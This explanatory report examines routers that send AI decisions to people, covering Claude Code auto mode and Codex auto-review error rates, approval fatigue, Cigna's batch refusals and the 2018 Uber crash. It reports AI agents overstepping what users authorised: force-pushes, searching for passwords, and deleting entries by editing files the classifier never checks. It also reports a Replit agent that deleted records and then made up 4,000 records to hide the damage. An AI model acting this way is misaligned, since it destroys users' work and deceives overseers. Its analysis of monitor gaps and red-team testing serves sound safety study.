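Pr_out is the probability over inputs from outside the training distribution, and *δ* is the largest share of those inputs that the AI may decide alone. To use the method, a designer needs to know how much more likely each input is among the outside cases than among the training cases. This requires some idea of what the unfamiliar cases will look like, which is hardest to form for cases nobody expected.

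### The decisive fact is missing from the record

Mozannar and colleagues use *X* for the features that the AI and the router see, and *Z* for what the person sees, which may include other information. For example, a doctor can talk to the patient, and a claims handler may remember that the garage on a claim sent in three odd invoices last month.

Suppose 100 claims have identical records. The AI approves all of them and is right about 95. In the other five, the garage inflated the bill, and a reviewer who knows the garage would spot it. The router can't tell the five from the 95, so it has to treat all 100 alike or pick some at random. Escalating them all prevents five wrong decisions but takes 100 reviews, so it is worthwhile only if *k* is below 0.05. If *k* is higher, the best possible router misses all five exceptions, and neither a more accurate AI nor a better-calibrated score would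 change this.

The remedy is to get the fact into the record, as the free-text box on German tax returns does.

### A router with the AI's blind spots

A router that runs on the same model as the AI can misread a question in the same way. Shi and colleagues tested a setup in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini both answered questions and decided whether the AI or a person should answer each one. As a router, it read only the question. They instructed it to choose the AI by default and a person when the question matched one of five patterns, such as social manipulation or facts that anyone could look up online. In one version, they also gave it eight worked examples.

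On average, the router without examples scored 1.1 points below the AI alone, and the router with examples scored 1.2 points below. Both were about 15 points below a perfect router. The routers beat the AI by about five points on a set of questions about whether an AI was lying, but trailed it by about seven on a set about cultural knowledge.

Shared blind spots are only one possible explanation. The five patterns came from the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, and they don't seem to have carried over to the new questions. The problem may partly be, again, that the router faced inputs unlike those it was designed for. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it didn't include a different model as the router.

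A different model may help less than one might hope, because two models from different companies still tend to fail on the same questions. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's.

Another approach uses the model's internal activity instead of its stated judgment. Shi and colleagues trained several such probes and confidence estimators on a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. On one set of factual questions, the model got 7.9% right and people got 80.4%. The probe-based router matched the people, but so would sending every question to a person. The harder test used 105 transcripts in which an AI agent might be sabotaging its task. The model got 63.8% right, people got 61.0%, and a perfect router would have reached 83.8%. The best of the trained routers reached 66.7%.

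### Reviewers whose skill changes

A router that compares the AI with a person needs an up-to-date estimate of the person. If reviewers have improved since its training, it leaves cases with the AI that they would now get right. If they have got worse, it sends them cases they will get wrong. (The cases it sends can also change how they work, which is a separate problem.)

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. A router trained on their average performance would misjudge them for much of the day.

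To measure the effect of this, the researchers compared an ordinary router with routers that account for time. In one test, simulated reviewers labeled small photographs in sequences of 50, following the accuracy curves of three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy fell sharply after about the 30th image, the time-aware routers raised the whole system's accuracy from 90.4% to about 93.8%. For the other two, the gains were about two points and one point. On chest X-rays, with a reviewer who tired over the working week, average AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.837, although the researchers had exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

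The photograph results roughly held when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, with gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With only 200 answers per annotator, the smallest gain could be due to chance.

Most of the benefit came from learning reviewers' usual daily pattern. Withholding all feedback on their recent answers reduced that benefit by at most 0.36 points. Feedback matters more when a reviewer departs from the pattern, but the router receives it only for cases it escalates. A router that has come to rate a tired reviewer as unreliable sends them very few cases, so it may not detect when they recover.

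### Limits on learning the best router

The same gap in feedback affects what a router can learn about the AI. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that starts out not knowing how accurate the AI is at each confidence level and finds out only from completed expert reviews, which also arrive late. The cost of learning is called regret, meaning the total extra loss compared with a system that knew the accuracies from the start. With *K* confidence levels and *T* queries, the proposed algorithm's regret grows no faster than

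*K* · log *T* / *γ*

apart from a constant factor, where *γ* is the smallest gap between the accuracy at any level and the point at which escalation becomes worthwhile. If a level sits almost exactly at that point, *γ* is tiny and the bound is of little use, but regret still grows no faster than about √(*KT*). Four times as many queries then means roughly twice the regret, so the average loss per query halves.

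That result is encouraging, but it concerns only the best rule based on confidence levels. The 1,000 claims scored at 95% are 95% correct on average, so a system could learn that rule perfectly and still miss the 40 exceptions among them.

Good routers can also be computationally hard to find. Mozannar and colleagues consider problems where a classifier and a router, each drawing one straight boundary through the data, can work with the reviewer to make no errors. They prove that even for these problems, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists think is false. Without a router, finding a perfect straight boundary is easy when one exists. The result concerns the worst case, and the paper also offers an exact method for moderately sized problems and an approximate one that did well in tests. Still,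 a team whose router performs badly can't conclude that no good router exists.

Charusaie and Samadi prove that finding the best fixed rule is NP-hard when people can review only a limited share of cases. A fixed rule must treat identical cases identically, so it has to fit whole groups of identical cases into the available review time, like packing objects of different sizes into a knapsack. This difficulty goes away if the router may escalate a random share of a group. An office with many small groups would lose little by using a fixed rule anyway, because it would leave little review time unused.

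Their analysis of how much data a router needs is more useful in practice. Part of the error in meeting a constraint, such as a cap on reviews, shrinks roughly with √(log *n* / *n*), where *n* is the number of cases used to tune the router, so halving that part takes a little over four times the data. Another part depends on how accurate the underlying probability estimates are, and more tuning data doesn't reduce it, so if the AI is badly overconfident about some kind of case, tuning the threshold won't correct that.

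### Harmful sequences of routine steps

An AI agent takes many steps to carry out a task, so a router that checks them one at a time can judge each step correctly and still misjudge the task as a whole.

Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a shared folder so that a colleague can check it. An hour later, it makes the folder public so that a designer can download a logo. Each step is routine, but together they leak the list. Lowering the router's threshold might not help, because a person who saw only one step would probably approve it too. The router or the reviewer has to check both steps together, and a task of 47 steps has 1,081 pairs and even more combinations of three.

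Small independent risks can also add up. If each of the 47 steps has a 1% chance of doing harm and *k* is 0.05, Chow's rule escalates none of them. This is correct for each step taken separately, since 47 reviews would cost as much as 2.35 harmful steps and the expected number of harmful steps is 0.47. But the chance that at least one step does harm is about 38%. If a single review of the whole plan cost as much as five ordinary reviews, or 0.25 harmful steps, and caught most of the harm, it would be worthwhile, but a router that evaluates only single steps cannot request it.

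In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) argues that this mismatch explains several recent accidents. People authorise a task, the software checks individual operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. In one example, reported in *Fortune*, a coding agent from Replit worked for an investor for eight days and on the ninth deleted 1,206 records of executives. It then made up 4,000 user records to cover the damage.

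The argument is sound, but the example is weaker than it looks. Deleting 1,206 records is dangerous in itself, so a simple rule about deletions could have caught it without any view of the whole sequence. Another of Huang's cases fits a different cause, in which the decisive fact is missing from the record. A researcher at Meta told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval, but the agent's memory system dropped the instruction and the agent began deleting emails.

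Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, about nine on average, and send the ones it was unsure of to people. This helped with reading comprehension and fact-finding but not with the three sets of deception questions. When the model was asked whether the assistant in a conversation about gardening was behaving suspiciously, it might produce only questions about gardening, so nobody would see the question about the assistant's behaviour.

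Huang describes a proposal from Google DeepMind to assign a task to an agent only if software can verify the outcome. This check would catch a leaked customer list if someone had specified that the list must stay private. The rule would also exclude much of the open-ended work that people now give to coding agents. The routers for those agents mostly judge one action at a time, and some actions never reach them.

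## What does a deployed router for AI coding agents get wrong?

Claude Code's auto mode is an unusually well-documented router. Anthropic, which sells it, published its design and error rates on 25 March 2026, and university researchers published a stress test in April. Together they point to two faults. The router often allows a specific dangerous action on the basis of a vague instruction, and by design it never checks some actions that can do the same damage.

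### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. The first includes tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and any actions the user has allowed by rule. The second includes edits to files inside the project folder. Actions in both tiers run without going to the classifier. Anthropic reasons that routine edits shouldn't have to wait for a check, and that people can review them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. All other actions are in the third tier and go to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project.

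Auto mode therefore has two routers in sequence. Fixed rules select which actions go to the classifier, which then allows or blocks each one.

The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, works in two stages. The first quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. Allowed actions run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the second reviews the same material, reasoning step by step, and either confirms the block or lifts it.

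Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. This prevents the agent's explanations from swaying the classifier toward approval, but it also leaves out some useful facts. If an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

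Claude Code returns a blocked action to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way. It goes back to asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A wrongly blocked action therefore usually leads to a retry rather than a false escalation. A dangerous action that the classifier allows is a missed exception.

### What the second stage gains and loses

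Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The most important contains 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. For example, an agent that can't log in might search the computer for other people's passwords.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
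|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions the first stage blocked, so it can reduce false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. In these tests, it lifted about 95% of the blocks on harmless actions and about 11% of those on overeager ones. It distinguishes the two fairly well, but the blocks it lifted on overeager actions still more than doubled the share of them that were missed.

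Anthropic accepted this because the first stage alone would block too many harmless actions. Out of 250, it would block about 21, enough to bring back manual approval. The two stages together would block about one.

The 17% figure is much less certain than the 0.4%. It corresponds to about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, even if those 52 were a random sample. They weren't, because Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or it was flagged afterwards, which leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune the first stage, so the results may look better than they would on new cases. The company has a commercial interest in good numbers, though it calls 17% "the honest number" and warns against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

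An agent that keeps trying gives the classifier more chances to miss. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the documentation for these settings, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. Suppose an agent makes three dangerous attempts in a row, and the classifier misses each with an independent 17% chance. It would block all three only 57% of the time. In the other 43% of cases, at least one would run before the three-block rule brought in the user. (Successive attempts are probably similar, so the real figure is likely to be lower.)

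Some runs, such as those started by a script, have no user to consult. At launch, Claude Code ended such a run after repeated blocks. According to the newer documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, so the agent can keep trying other approaches with nobody watching.

### Vague instructions read as consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

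A user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes). The agent decides to force-push, which overwrites the code's existing history and can destroy other people's work. The classifier identifies the force-push as dangerous but treats the user's request as permission, even though the user may only have wanted a tidier description. It can make the same mistake when the user approved a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

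In this version of the problem, the decisive fact is missing from the record, because the classifier has the user's words but not what the user meant by them. A claims handler has to judge whether a garage inflated a bill, but here the user already knows the answer, and a single question would settle it. It is hard to know when to ask, since an agent that asked about every vague instruction would be back to manual approval.

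When Claude Code splits a task among several agents, it becomes harder to trace what the user consented to. Each subagent receives its instructions from another agent, in the place where a user's message would normally appear, so everything the subagent does can look authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when an agent hands out work, while the user's original request is still visible, and again when the results come back.

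The classifier can also lose track of clear instructions. If a user writes "don't push", it will block pushes, but it rereads the conversation each time rather than storing the rule. When Claude Code condenses a long conversation, the instruction can be lost, much as the Meta researcher's agent lost her request to wait for approval. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule instead.

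### A test made of ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how auto mode handles this kind of ambiguity. They work at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, so they weren't testing their own product, but they set out to find where auto mode fails.

They wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts varied in how specific they were, how many targets they might cover and how much was at stake. One prompt named the exact job to cancel, while a vaguer one said only that the user's stale job "could use attention". For each prompt, a fixed rule used details such as ticket number and owner to determine which targets the user had authorised. The agent could also access similar targets that it was supposed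 to leave alone.

The agent, running on Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were unsafe because they went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81% (margin of error about 74% to 87%).

| | Unsafe, allowed | Unsafe, blocked | Safe, allowed | Safe, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier reviewed | 64 | 27 | 47 | 22 |
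| File edits it never saw | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| All actions | 115 | 27 | 89 | 22 |

The classifier wrongly allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it reviewed, or 70%. It also blocked 32% of the safe actions it reviewed, so it had trouble telling safe actions from unsafe ones and wasn't simply too lenient.

A more cautious setting would not fix that. When the prompts concerned production systems, where mistakes matter more, auto mode missed 75% of unsafe actions instead of 88%, but it also blocked 35% of safe ones instead of 9%.

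The classifier may also be more likely to flag actions that look sweeping. Auto mode missed 94% of unsafe actions when the prompt named a single target and 78% when it covered a broad range. This evidence is weak because the mix of tasks differed between the two groups and the pattern didn't hold within the job-cancellation tasks.

Ji and colleagues used another Anthropic model, Claude Opus, to label the actions. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44. Reversing the other six would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

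### Actions the router never sees

The other 51 missed actions were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored object, it removed the entry from the file that listed the jobs or objects. It wasn't trying to evade the check. Nothing checked the edit when it deleted a colleague's job from "jobs.json", though the classifier might have blocked a command to cancel the same job.

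The two faults combine in a simple way. Let *u* be the share of unsafe actions that bypass the classifier and *m*_c the share it misses among those it sees. The overall miss rate is

*m* = *u* + (1 − *u*) · *m*_c

In this test, *u* is 51/142, or 36%, and *m*_c is 70%, so *m* is 81%. A perfect classifier would lower *m* only to 36%. Sending every edit to the existing classifier would lower *m* only to 70%, if it judged the edits as badly as it judged everything else. To do well on these tasks, auto mode would have to send more edits to the classifier and the classifier would have to be more accurate.

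The 36% depends heavily on the test's design, because Ji and colleagues used imitation command-line tools and kept the records of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. On a real computing cluster, removing a line from a local file wouldn't usually cancel a job. One kind of task, deleting stored files, produced 78 of the 115 misses, including 49 of the 51 file edits. Without those tasks, auto mode would have missed 64% of unsafe actions.

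Still, a file edit can take effect without the classifier's review. Ji and colleagues point to projects whose files control servers or data pipelines. An edit to one of these files often takes effect only when a later command applies it, and the classifier reviews that command. But if another program picks up the change automatically, there may be no later command to review. Version control could restore the old file, but not a job that the edit had already cancelled.

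Auto mode also made little difference to how many tasks the agent completed safely. The agent completed about 38 of the 128 tasks without touching anything it shouldn't when all permission checks were off, and about 42 when auto mode was on. Most of the gain came from service restarts, where the classifier blocked some unauthorised commands. Ji and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so a difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

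### Why 17% and 81% are both right

Ji and colleagues say the April result does not refute Anthropic's figure, because the two tests cover different kinds of action.

Anthropic's 17% is the share missed among dangerous actions that came up in its employees' ordinary work and that somebody noticed. The 81% comes from tasks where Ji and colleagues placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones, and it includes file edits that skipped the classifier. Comparing 17% with 70% is fairer because both measure the classifier's judgment, but the cases behind the 70% are still much harder.

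The classifier's miss rate on ordinary traffic depends on how often ambiguous cases come up, so neither the stress test nor Anthropic's set of 52 dangerous actions measures it. If a fifth of the dangerous actions that reach the classifier in ordinary use were as hard as those in the stress test, and the rest were like Anthropic's 52, it would miss about 28% of them. If half were that hard, it would miss about 44%. To find the real mix, someone would have to check a random sample of the actions that auto mode allowed.

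Even then, users can't tell from a miss rate how much danger they face, because it doesn't measure how often agents attempt dangerous actions. Missing 28% of them may lead to little harm if agents attempt one a month, but a great deal if they attempt one an hour.

### What has changed since March

In March, auto mode was a research preview available on Team plans, and it needed an administrator's approval, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment in which auto mode caught far more planted dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. In late October, Anthropic announced that the following week auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

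Auto mode has since become the default for still more Claude Code sessions. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, according to a later edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. That version was out by 12 November, when Soldani (2026) checked *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* against the later version 2.1.322. Users can still choose another mode and organisations can turn auto mode off, but many people now rely on the classifier without having chosen it.

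Anthropic has also changed the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic for two weeks, inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic studied the attacks the classifier missed and gave it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested it with attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

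Testing on unseen attacks gives better evidence than retesting on familiar ones, although Anthropic, which published the result, is an interested party. But the attacks were more malicious than anything an overeager agent would normally do, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. A classifier could get better at detecting sabotage and still allow a force-push when the user had only asked the agent to "clean up the PR".

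Some newer rules deal with consent more directly. By default, the classifier now blocks the agent from deleting certain resources the agent didn't create unless the user named them. On shared computing clusters, it blocks changes that reach beyond the resource the user named. If a command uses a variable to specify what to delete and the classifier can't tell what the variable refers to, it blocks the command until the agent writes out the exact location. The classifier can check whether the user named a target more easily than whether the user would have agreed. It also sees whether there is unsaved work before a command that could discard it, which is one of the facts that had been missing from the record.

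A study of explicit rules gives some reason to expect this approach to help. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested AI models as classifiers on 2,643 synthetic agent actions, using 28 rules about what to block. He then clarified each rule with examples of what it did and didn't cover. The share of violations caught rose by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points for all 23 models available for the comparison, and 21 of them also raised fewer false alarms. One model's catch rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%.

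Clearer rules can thus reduce both errors at once. However, Beno works for Agent Approve, a company whose business is approving agents' actions, and his test measures how well models follow written rules, not whether those rules match what a particular user wanted, which is where auto mode went wrong.

Anthropic's documentation still lists local file operations in the working folder among the actions allowed by default. The classifier does check writes to certain protected locations, as well as commits and pushes, which record changes and send them elsewhere. It can block a commit or push if the code would leak secrets when run. This lets it catch some harmful edits after they are made, but not those that take effect as soon as the agent saves the file.

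### OpenAI's automatic reviewer

OpenAI has published comparable figures for Codex, its competing coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox that by default limits its edits to chosen folders and blocks network access. It must request approval to do anything outside those limits. In Auto-review mode, a second AI agent decides on these requests instead of the user.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) developed auto-review at OpenAI and describe its use there in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

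The high approval rate shows that the reviewer rarely stops the agent, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. To estimate how often the reviewer misses overeager behaviour, Trębacz and colleagues tested it on synthetic examples, and it caught 90.3%. Its 9.7% miss rate is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but synthetic cases may be easier to catch than real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed only 5.7% of synthetic examples of data leaks. The two companies tested different actions, so the figures can't show which reviewer is better.

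The reviewers also work from different information. OpenAI's reviewer can see the agent's messages and command results and can look things up, so it might be able to find out where the name "abc123" came from. When Anthropic tried giving its classifier the agent's messages and command results, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. Seeing more may also give a reviewer more ways to be misled, and OpenAI's testers tricked its reviewer into approving commands it should have refused.

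Codex has a similar problem with file edits. OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, lists as one of its limits that it evaluates only the agent's requests to cross a boundary. The sandbox restricts what an unreviewed action can affect, which is safer than trusting every edit. But if "jobs.json" is in a folder that Codex may edit, the agent can delete a colleague's job from it without review.

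Users can widen such gaps. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program outside the sandbox. Anthropic found many similar rules among Claude Code users. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules so that those commands still reach the classifier. OpenAI advises Codex users to write narrower rules, such as allowing only a particular test command.

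## What goes wrong after an exception is sent to a person?

A case can still end badly after a router correctly identifies it as an exception. The person who receives it may approve it without proper scrutiny, get it too late to act, or be busy with hundreds of others that arrived in the same hour. The reviewers' error rate, *h* in the claims-office formula, therefore depends on which cases the router sends, how many, and when.

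### Approval fatigue

In Claude Code's manual mode, the user has to approve each risky command, and most of those commands are harmless. In 2026, Anthropic tested how well people pay attention under these conditions. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.)

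Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions.

The testers caught little that the classifier missed. Of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, the testers blocked six. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have blocked about 16. Using both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have interrupted people all day.

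The artificial setting probably made the testers perform worse than working programmers would. They had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop from 17% to 5%, because the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Even with these caveats, 13.6% is hard to interpret as a good result for manual approval.

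Figures from real use suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show careless review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only one command in 100 were dangerous. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they evidently do read some requests. Plans may get more scrutiny because they come up less often than commands and describe the work in terms that users care about. However, users may reject a plan just because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch.

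Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who chooses manual approval and for what work.

Many users turn off approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips every prompt, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. False escalations therefore do more harm than they seemed to in the claims office example, where reviewers were assumed to treat every case with the same care. If 50 false escalations teach a user to click "approve" without reading, that user won't properly review the real exception that comes next.

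### How the mix of cases affects reviewers

Reviewers' accuracy can change even when they are paying attention. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a router sends people mostly one kind of case.

Routers tend to escalate a disproportionate share of cases of a kind that is rare in the training data, because the AI is less sure about them. In one set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. Three standard routing methods, set to escalate about 10% of test images overall, escalated between 38% and 48% of the images in that class. A hospital may want this, but it gives the radiologist a set of images very different from the usual mix.

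To see how the mix of escalated cases affects people, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 online participants to sort 150 galaxy images into "smooth" and "non-smooth". All the images came from a set that a router had escalated. One group got an even mix, another got 90% smooth galaxies and the last got 10%. Nobody told the participants the proportions or whether their answers were right.

| Share of smooth galaxies in the set | Accuracy on smooth galaxies |
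|---|---|
| 90% | 62% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 10% | 79% |

People were worse at recognising smooth galaxies when there were more of them. The smooth galaxies were no harder in one set than in another, because the images in every group came from the same pool.

Studies of airport screening and mammography would suggest the opposite. In those studies, people tend to miss rare things, such as weapons or tumours, because they get used to not finding them. Pesenti and colleagues think their participants behaved more like students in a multiple-choice exam who have answered "A" six times in a row and begin to doubt it. After long runs of the same answer, participants in the lopsided groups were more likely to switch to a wrong one. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than the differences in accuracy.

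Overall accuracy was 75% with the even mix and about 65% with the lopsided ones, but the overall effect of the mix was not statistically significant. The participants were also amateurs sorting galaxies, and a radiologist who knows that the router sends mostly suspicious images may not expect an even split. Telling reviewers roughly what mix to expect would take little effort, and it is one of the remedies that Pesenti and colleagues suggest.

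The study is a problem for the routing rules described earlier, which assume that a reviewer's chance of being right depends only on the reviewer and the case. If it also depends on what else is in the queue, a team can measure its reviewers on a random sample, design the best router for those measurements, and find that the reviewers perform differently once the router is running.

### Refusals at 1.2 seconds each

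Fatigue and false expectations affect people who are supposed to judge each case. An organisation can also arrange the work so that nobody judges individual cases.

Cigna, a large US health insurer, used a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), in which software compared the procedure on each claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair was on Cigna's list of acceptable combinations, the claim could go through automatically. Other claims went to a company doctor, who could refuse payment. As designed, this resembles the Medicare rule that a clinician must review every refusal.

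ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that Cigna's doctors used a claim-review system to refuse more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused about 60,000 in a month. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening patients' files.

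Doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal, less than a third of the time a postal keyer spends on an envelope. At that rate, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. They would have taken 10,000 hours at two minutes each.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software rather than AI, that it helped doctors get paid faster for common, inexpensive procedures, and that nobody went without care because the review took place after treatment. The last point is fair, but a patient whose claim Cigna refused could still get the bill. Whether the software was AI also matters little for routing. It sent the mismatches to a person, as designed, but the person did little more than sign.

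Leaders of a US House committee demanded information from Cigna in May 2023, and patients sued the company in California that July. In March 2025, a federal judge allowed part of the case to go ahead, without finding that Cigna had broken the law.

An insurer that checked only whether a doctor had signed each refusal would have found nothing wrong. The time spent on each case is a better check, but it can also mislead, because a doctor who leaves a file open for five minutes without reading it will appear in the log to have reviewed it carefully.

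### A handover with no time left

Some exceptions reach a person too late for that person to act. The best-documented example involves a self-driving car in 2018. Self-driving cars have changed a great deal since then, but any system that hands over control while something is moving has the same timing problem.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to be ready to take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

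| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with lasers, detects her, and the software classifies her as "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, but does not predict that she will enter the car's path |
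| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, the car begins to slow down and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after | The operator brakes |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded its record of the object's earlier movements, so it repeatedly failed to recognize that Herzberg was crossing the road. Uber also had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

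Uber added the one-second delay deliberately, because the software had been raising false alarms and the company didn't want the car to brake hard for each one. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over. It reduced false escalations by making every escalation later. At about 43 miles an hour, the car covered some 19 metres during that second, and it was less than four metres from Herzberg when the alert sounded.

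A handover can work only if the time left is longer than the time the person needs to react plus the time the action takes. Suppose a driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and the car can then brake at 7 metres per second squared. From 44 miles an hour, the car travels about 30 metres before the driver brakes and 28 metres afterwards, so the alert has to sound about 2.9 seconds before the car would otherwise hit something. In the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the software was still switching between "vehicle" and "other" at that point. It had detected something more than two seconds earlier but hadn't classified it reliably enough to trigger an alarm.

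The alert was useless, but the operator was also supposed to watch the road the whole time and act without waiting for one. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This operator had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked back at the road about a second before impact. The Board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing its risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works, which is similar to approving the 50th command without reading it.

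Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### Why waiting grows so fast

A careful reviewer who receives each case well before a decision is due can still fail because there are too many cases. As the workload increases, the average wait grows slowly at first, then very steeply as the reviewer runs out of spare time.

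Take one reviewer who handles cases in the order they arrive. Let *S* be the average time a review takes, *λ* the average number of cases that arrive per unit of time, and *ρ* = *λS* the share of time that the reviewer is busy, known as utilisation. A new case finds on average *L* cases ahead of it, counting any that the reviewer is working on, and each of them takes *S* to finish. The average wait is therefore

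*W* = *L* · *S*

The number of cases in the system must also equal the arrival rate times how long each case stays there, a result called Little's law:

*L* = *λ*(*W* + *S*)

Putting the second equation into the first gives *W* = *ρ*(*W* + *S*), and so

*W* = *S* · *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)

| Utilisation | Average wait, in review times | Average wait if a review takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 20 minutes |
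| 95% | 19 | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 8 hours 15 minutes |

Raising a reviewer's utilisation from 95% to 99% adds only about 4% to their work but makes the average wait more than five times as long. This happens because cases arrive in clumps, and the reviewer can clear the resulting backlog only in spare time. If ten cases pile up by chance, clearing the backlog takes on average 50 times the average review time at 80% utilisation, but 1,000 times at 99%. At 99%, another clump will almost certainly arrive before the backlog is cleared.

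The formula assumes that cases arrive independently and that review times vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took the same time, the average wait would be half as long. Waits are much shorter still when a large team shares one queue. With 70 reviewers at 95% utilisation, the average wait is only about a sixth of one review time, because somebody is usually about to finish.

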